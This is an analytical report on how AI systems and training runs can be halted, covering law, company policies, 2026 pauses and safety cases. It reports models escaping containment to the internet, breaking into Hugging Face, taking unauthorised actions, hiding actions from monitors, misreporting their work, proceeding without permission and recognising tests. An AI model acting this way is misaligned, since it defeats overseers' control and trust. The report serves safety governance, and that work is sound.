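The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for stopping a high-risk system between its supplier and the organisation using it. Article 14(4)(e) requires the supplier to give the people overseeing the system a stop button or something similar. Article 26(5) requires the organisation to suspend the system if it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Regulators can order a system off the market, but the Act gives none of them control of the stop button. The National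 Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so neither article is binding yet. The Act also limits "high-risk" to particular uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, so an agent that moves customer records would probably not be covered.

South Korea lets the head of any central government agency require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. However, the minister responsible may only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use one it never installed. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole government, with no dedicated organisation behind it, would work in an emergency.

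Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is clearer about who has to act. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies can also require a suspension. But these duties begin only after an incident, when some of the harm may already have happened.

The United States has no federal law for stopping a running AI system. In June 2026, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and later restored access in stages.

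The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill before Congress, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, or shut a system down. It would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a dedicated power to order these measures after certain incidents. The developer would have to preserve the model and its activity data, which would help investigators find out what had happened. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with one cosponsor. The House referred it to a subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure, and it had not become law by 4 October.

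Suspending one pattern of use would be much less disruptive than withdrawing a whole model, so officials would have less reason to hesitate. But the bill doesn't say in what order to apply its measures, and it doesn't cover the servers, processors or power supply behind an agent. Cutting off the model would stop the agent from planning new steps, but a command it had already issued on a customer's server could still finish.

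## Halt conditions for training and releasing AI models

A developer can also act before anyone uses a model as an agent, by halting its training or withholding its release. Training usually begins with pretraining, in which thousands of processors adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until it predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A training run is one continuous stretch of training and may last weeks or months.

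A training run is much easier to halt than a chemical reactor. The software regularly saves a checkpoint of the weights, so staff can stop the run and resume it a month later with little lost work. But a stored model is in a safe state only if nobody can steal it. Employees may also still be using an earlier version for real work after the run stops. In reinforcement learning, the model acts during training, so any agents it is running have to stop too.

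### The if-then policies

In 2023, AI companies began to publish "if-then" rules. If a model shows a specified dangerous ability before specified safeguards exist, the company will stop training it or not release it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies as they stood in December 2025.

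| What the policy sets conditions for halting | Developers |
|---|---|
| Both development and release | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
| Release only | Naver, Amazon, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

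A company that writes such a rule chooses the trigger before it has a valuable model waiting for release. But the wording often leaves the decision open, as with "sufficiently minimise", which sets no measurable limit. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold "and cannot be mitigated", so someone at Meta must first conclude that no safeguard would work. Only seven of the twelve policies include an intention to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, and a company can miss a halt if its tests underestimate those abilities.

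Two sets of rules now support these promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, though they can still choose to promise little in it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define at least one level of risk that the model has not yet reached, so there should always be another threshold ahead.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

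METR's entry for Anthropic describes a policy that the company replaced on 24 February 2026. That month, Semafor reported that the new version dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The argument for this change is that a careful company would do little to improve safety by stopping alone. Its rivals would soon build equally dangerous models, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and the company that paused would have less influence over what happened next.

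The condition releases a company from its promise when competition is fiercest, which is also when the company is most tempted to neglect safety. If three developers are equally advanced and each will pause only when it is ahead, none of them has to pause, even if all three would prefer that everyone did. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has contained a milder clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has to announce any such adjustment publicly.

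Anthropic has still paused some training and postponed a new model since dropping the pledge, but without it, outsiders find it harder to predict when the company will halt work.

### The halts of 2026

| When it happened or became public | What prompted it | What stopped | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | A US order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models | Both models, for all users | Restored access in stages |
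| 20 July | New kinds of failure while OpenAI staff used a long-running model | Staff access to that model | Built new tests and monitoring, then restored limited access |
| August | The Hugging Face intrusion and signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks of OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Strengthened its test environments and monitoring |
| August | The same | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Ran smaller ones first to study the model's behaviour |
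| Late August | Unauthorised actions by Anthropic's models during tests | Some training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Tightened access and built an automatic stop |
| 20 September | An OpenAI research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of its most advanced models | Attacked its own defences, repaired them and resumed on 1 October |
| Late September | Poor results in tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's release | Planned further training of the same base model |
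| 30 November | No incident, according to Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model, until January | Moved staff to safety and security work |

The US government ordered the first of these halts, and the companies decided on all the others. Only OpenAI's August halts were tied to a published capability threshold. Most of the halts followed something that had already gone wrong, so the if-then policies were a poor guide to when developers would stop.

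OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company's existing tests had not captured the long-running model's failures. OpenAI used those failures to write new tests before it restored access, which is better than rerunning the tests that had missed them.

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. The next day, without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold, it announced a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. A wider pause followed, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls OpenAI's first in response to safety concerns. The framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, so a company that already had them could continue without pausing, although Fortune writes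 that the framework had committed OpenAI to a pause.

OpenAI's August pause was selective. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the company stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then decided case by case what could safely resume, and moved safety research to the more secure environments first. OpenAI's later post, *Path to Astra*, says the largest run restarted on 28 August. A selective halt is less disruptive, so managers are more likely to order one, but outsiders can hardly tell how much work has stopped.

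Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* describes a 186-page report, published on 14 August, in which Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards laid out there. A little over two weeks later, Nolan reports, the company disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks. The two statements are compatible because the pause covered only part of the training, but outsiders couldn't check either of them.

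One of the incidents behind that pause resembles plan continuation. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 initially believed it was in a simulation and continued to believe this after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. Anthropic called this "motivated reasoning".

GPT-6.1 Astra failed at a hold point before release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to proceed without the user's permission. Holding it back was relatively easy because OpenAI had released the predecessor less than a month earlier. OpenAI now hopes to train future models from the same base. If it trains and retests until a version passes, that version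 may have passed by luck or learned to recognise the test. Later tests should therefore include some that nobody used to guide the training.

### What it took to restart

OpenAI's 11-day training pause in September began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack the environments meant to contain its models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and its methods for shutting down runs.

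An attack of this kind gives much better evidence than checking that the original error is gone. At Salem, staff restarted a reactor without noticing that its automatic trip had failed, whereas OpenAI looked for faults beyond the one it knew about. The company was still cautious in its conclusion, telling The Tribune only that its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online unnoticed, so there may be ways that take more effort.

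The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, found several new weaknesses during a pilot review. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told both groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. The company whose models had escaped thus judged its own repairs, whereas the US aviation regulator made airlines prove the repair of each 737 MAX before it flew again.

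Anthropic has since added a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Waiting alone provides no evidence about a model, but the delay will be useful if staff use it to run tests and if a bad result automatically extends it.

### Safety cases: proving that training may continue

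A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specified activity is safe enough to go ahead. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, although these are fairly new in AI.

A safety case for a training run might start with the claim that the model cannot harm anyone outside the company while it trains. That claim could depend on four others: that the model is unlikely to attempt an attack, that its environment would confine any attack, that monitors would detect it, and that staff could shut the run down in time. Each needs its own evidence, such as the results of attack tests or the measured delay between an alert and a shutdown. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest claim, which is hard to do when the company offers only a general assurance that it takes safety seriously.

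A safety case can also make protection look stronger than it is. If each of the four protections fails in one dangerous situation out of 100, and the failures are independent, all four will fail together only once in 100 million situations. But if one situation in 1,000 disables something all four rely on, such as a shared login system, the chance of total failure is about 1 in 1,000. An AI agent that looks for a way out is likely to search for such shared weaknesses, and OpenAI's agents found flaws that let them move from one system to the next. Multiplying the individual failure rates is therefore poor evidence of safety unless someone has tested the protections together.

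OpenAI set out guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they cover alignment (training a model to act as people intend), containment and monitoring. The guidelines do not require training to stop if there is no safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Mowshowitz doubts that the plan would be enough even if OpenAI carried it out in full, but thinks it would be a very large improvement.

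Some of the guidelines' practical details are stronger than their overall commitment. Developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels of recognition that block further progress. This helps keep test results reliable, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it does elsewhere. Programs that score the model should not see its step-by-step reasoning, since a model penalised for what it writes there could learn to hide its intentions. The guidelines also propose an alert that automatically pauses the affected run, which is safer than August's 30-minute rule because it doesn't depend on anyone answering the page.

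By November, OpenAI had gone somewhat further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It also says that frontier training should have no live internet access for now. These reviews are hold points, and they will need pass criteria written down before the test, which the Macondo crew lacked.

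A safety case should include halt conditions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the EU, requires OpenAI to document why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". Suppose the safety case for a training run assumes that monitors catch 95% of forbidden actions. If a test halfway through shows that they catch only 80%, the case no longer holds, and the run should stop until staff have written a new one.

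Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, the reverse of what happened before Challenger's last launch. The objection is that nobody can yet prove a very capable model is safe, so a strict requirement could halt training indefinitely. That would be an argument for smaller steps, because a company that can't show its largest run is safe may be able to show it for a smaller run with no internet access. Its results can then support the case for the next run.

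### Who can order the halt?

Executives can act fastest because they control the processors and have staff who know what each run is doing. OpenAI's executives took less than a day to announce their doubts about Astra. But executives also have the most to lose from a delay, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Employees offset some of the pressure to keep going. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused.

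OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a safety committee of the board oversees their decisions. The advisory group knows the technical evidence well, but it doesn't hold stop authority if the leaders can overrule it. The board committee is more independent because its members don't run the projects they review. It is poorly suited to handling urgent alerts, but decisions to restart training can usually wait for a meeting. OpenAI's November post says only that decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. A firmer rule would require the committee's consent before training resumes after any serious incident.

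Outside evaluators have no product to release, and those who work with several companies can compare them. METR and Redwood's findings suggest that outside evaluators notice things company staff miss. But an evaluator who can only publish a report depends on the company to act on it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. That would let them see problems sooner. They would also need someone outside the company they could ask for a halt, because people who work together can talk each other into the same mistake, as staff from two companies did on the Deepwater Horizon.

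Only governments can make every company in their territory stop at once. Amodei proposes that regulators should be able to block commercial releases as well as internal training and use. OpenAI's proposals would give governments less power. Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). But according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the role of the government's AI testing centre under the company's planned federal framework would be to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the company's proposed international standards would not automatically bring licences or compulsory approval either.

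A government veto calls for caution, for good reasons. Officials may know less about a model than its developer does, take months to decide, or use the power against companies they dislike. The power can also be blunt, as in June 2026, when an order cut off every user from both Anthropic models. However, a regulator that can only recommend a halt can be ignored, just like a refinery worker who can only advise the operator to shut down.

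The power to stop a training run can also be separate from the power to restart it. Executives, monitoring systems and embedded evaluators could each have the power to pause a run, since a needless pause does relatively little harm. After a serious incident, an outside body could be required to confirm the repairs before the run restarts, with a deadline so that it can't block the work by doing nothing.

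### Thresholds that trigger too late

A capability threshold protects people only if a company's models reach it before they cause harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had not classed any model as Critical. Models below the threshold had therefore already done what a halt in training was supposed to prevent.

AI that improves AI raises the same problem. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it is a research agent better than human scientists, or if it speeds up progress to about five times the 2024 rate for several months. If "several" means three, the second condition is met only after the company has made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. The first might be met earlier, but people could argue at length about whether a model is "better than human scientists".

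Some thresholds are also inherently hard to detect. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets three tiers for the risk that people lose control of a model. At the third, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading control, so a company can't count on monitoring to detect that a model has reached this tier. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

Developers can reduce the delay by halting at an earlier sign. OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical before it had proof, and its governance framework describes a similar practice for when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. A company could also base a halt condition on the quality of the test evidence, such as "stop if the model recognises more than one test in ten". Work would then halt before the tests became largely uninformative, though nobody yet knows the right figure.

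### What a pause costs

Delay does harm beyond lost sales. OpenAI says that stricter security has brought great cost and delays to its research, and it expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If that is right, a long halt also keeps useful tools from defenders while attackers continue to use the tools they already have.

The expected-loss rule helps less here than it did on an oil rig, because people disagree widely about how bad the outcome could be. Suppose, as a guess, that a pause costs $500 million and would completely prevent the harm. Under OpenAI's governance framework, an incident is severe if it kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. The pause is worthwhile only if the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 2 for a $1 billion loss, or 1 in 2,000 for a $1 trillion loss. Someone who thinks AI could permanently escape human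 control will put the loss even higher and will want to pause on very little evidence.

A developer that pauses also loses ground to rivals. According to Mathur, Amodei calls his company's six-week delay substantial because leading US developers are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to 12 months. A six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead, and a four-month pause would erase it. If these figures are right, all the leading US companies could pause together for a few months and still be ahead of China. Competition is therefore a much stronger argument against one company pausing alone than against a short joint pause.

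Companies also can't see what their rivals are doing. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained it had to pause, putting itself at some competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

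### A halt that covers every developer

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter in 2026 asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. Anthropic has called for one that is lawful, verifiable and effective. Lawfulness matters because competitors who agree to hold back products may break competition law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz.

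OpenAI made a more specific proposal hours after Amodei published his on 30 November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Before crossing a limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improved. For the first limit, the company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. The limits would act as a series of hold points for the whole industry, but the proposal does not specify who would enforce them.

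The proposal would base the limits on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. Developers can measure it throughout pretraining, long before they know whether the model has dangerous abilities such as hacking. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published figures for its own models, but nobody else can verify them because they come from its internal code. An inspector would have to measure every company's model on the same secret text, and a limit on perplexity alone would still miss abilities that a model gains from reinforcement learning.

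Inspectors could instead count chips and the calculations they perform. California's law defines a frontier model partly by whether its training used more than 10^26 calculations. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, a cluster of 100,000 chips would reach that threshold in about 29 days. It would need well over 100 megawatts of power, which is hard to hide. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips would take about eight years.

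Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, described in 2023 how inspectors might check what known chips were doing. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they were training. The developer would later hand over a record of the run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to check that the results matched the fingerprints. Inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory onwards, because the method can't detect a run on chips they don't know about. The scheme needs tamper-proof hardware and a way to inspect training without exposing trade secrets, so it couldn't support a treaty immediately.

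Even reliable inspections would leave gaps. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed limit on computation would weaken each year and need to be lowered. Companies could also keep using existing models under a ban on new training, including for research into the next ones, unless the agreement covered that as well.

Inspections can establish that a country has broken an agreement, but they can't make it stop. Its partners might threaten sanctions or cut off its supply of new chips, though it could keep using the chips it already has. The countries would also have to agree beforehand on who could lift a halt and on what evidence. If any one country could veto a restart, others might refuse to join. If a simple majority could order one, the members with the most to gain from resuming might push it through. Countries could start with a smaller commitment,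 a fixed-length pause that the government of any leading developer could call after a serious incident, with a joint inspection before training resumed.
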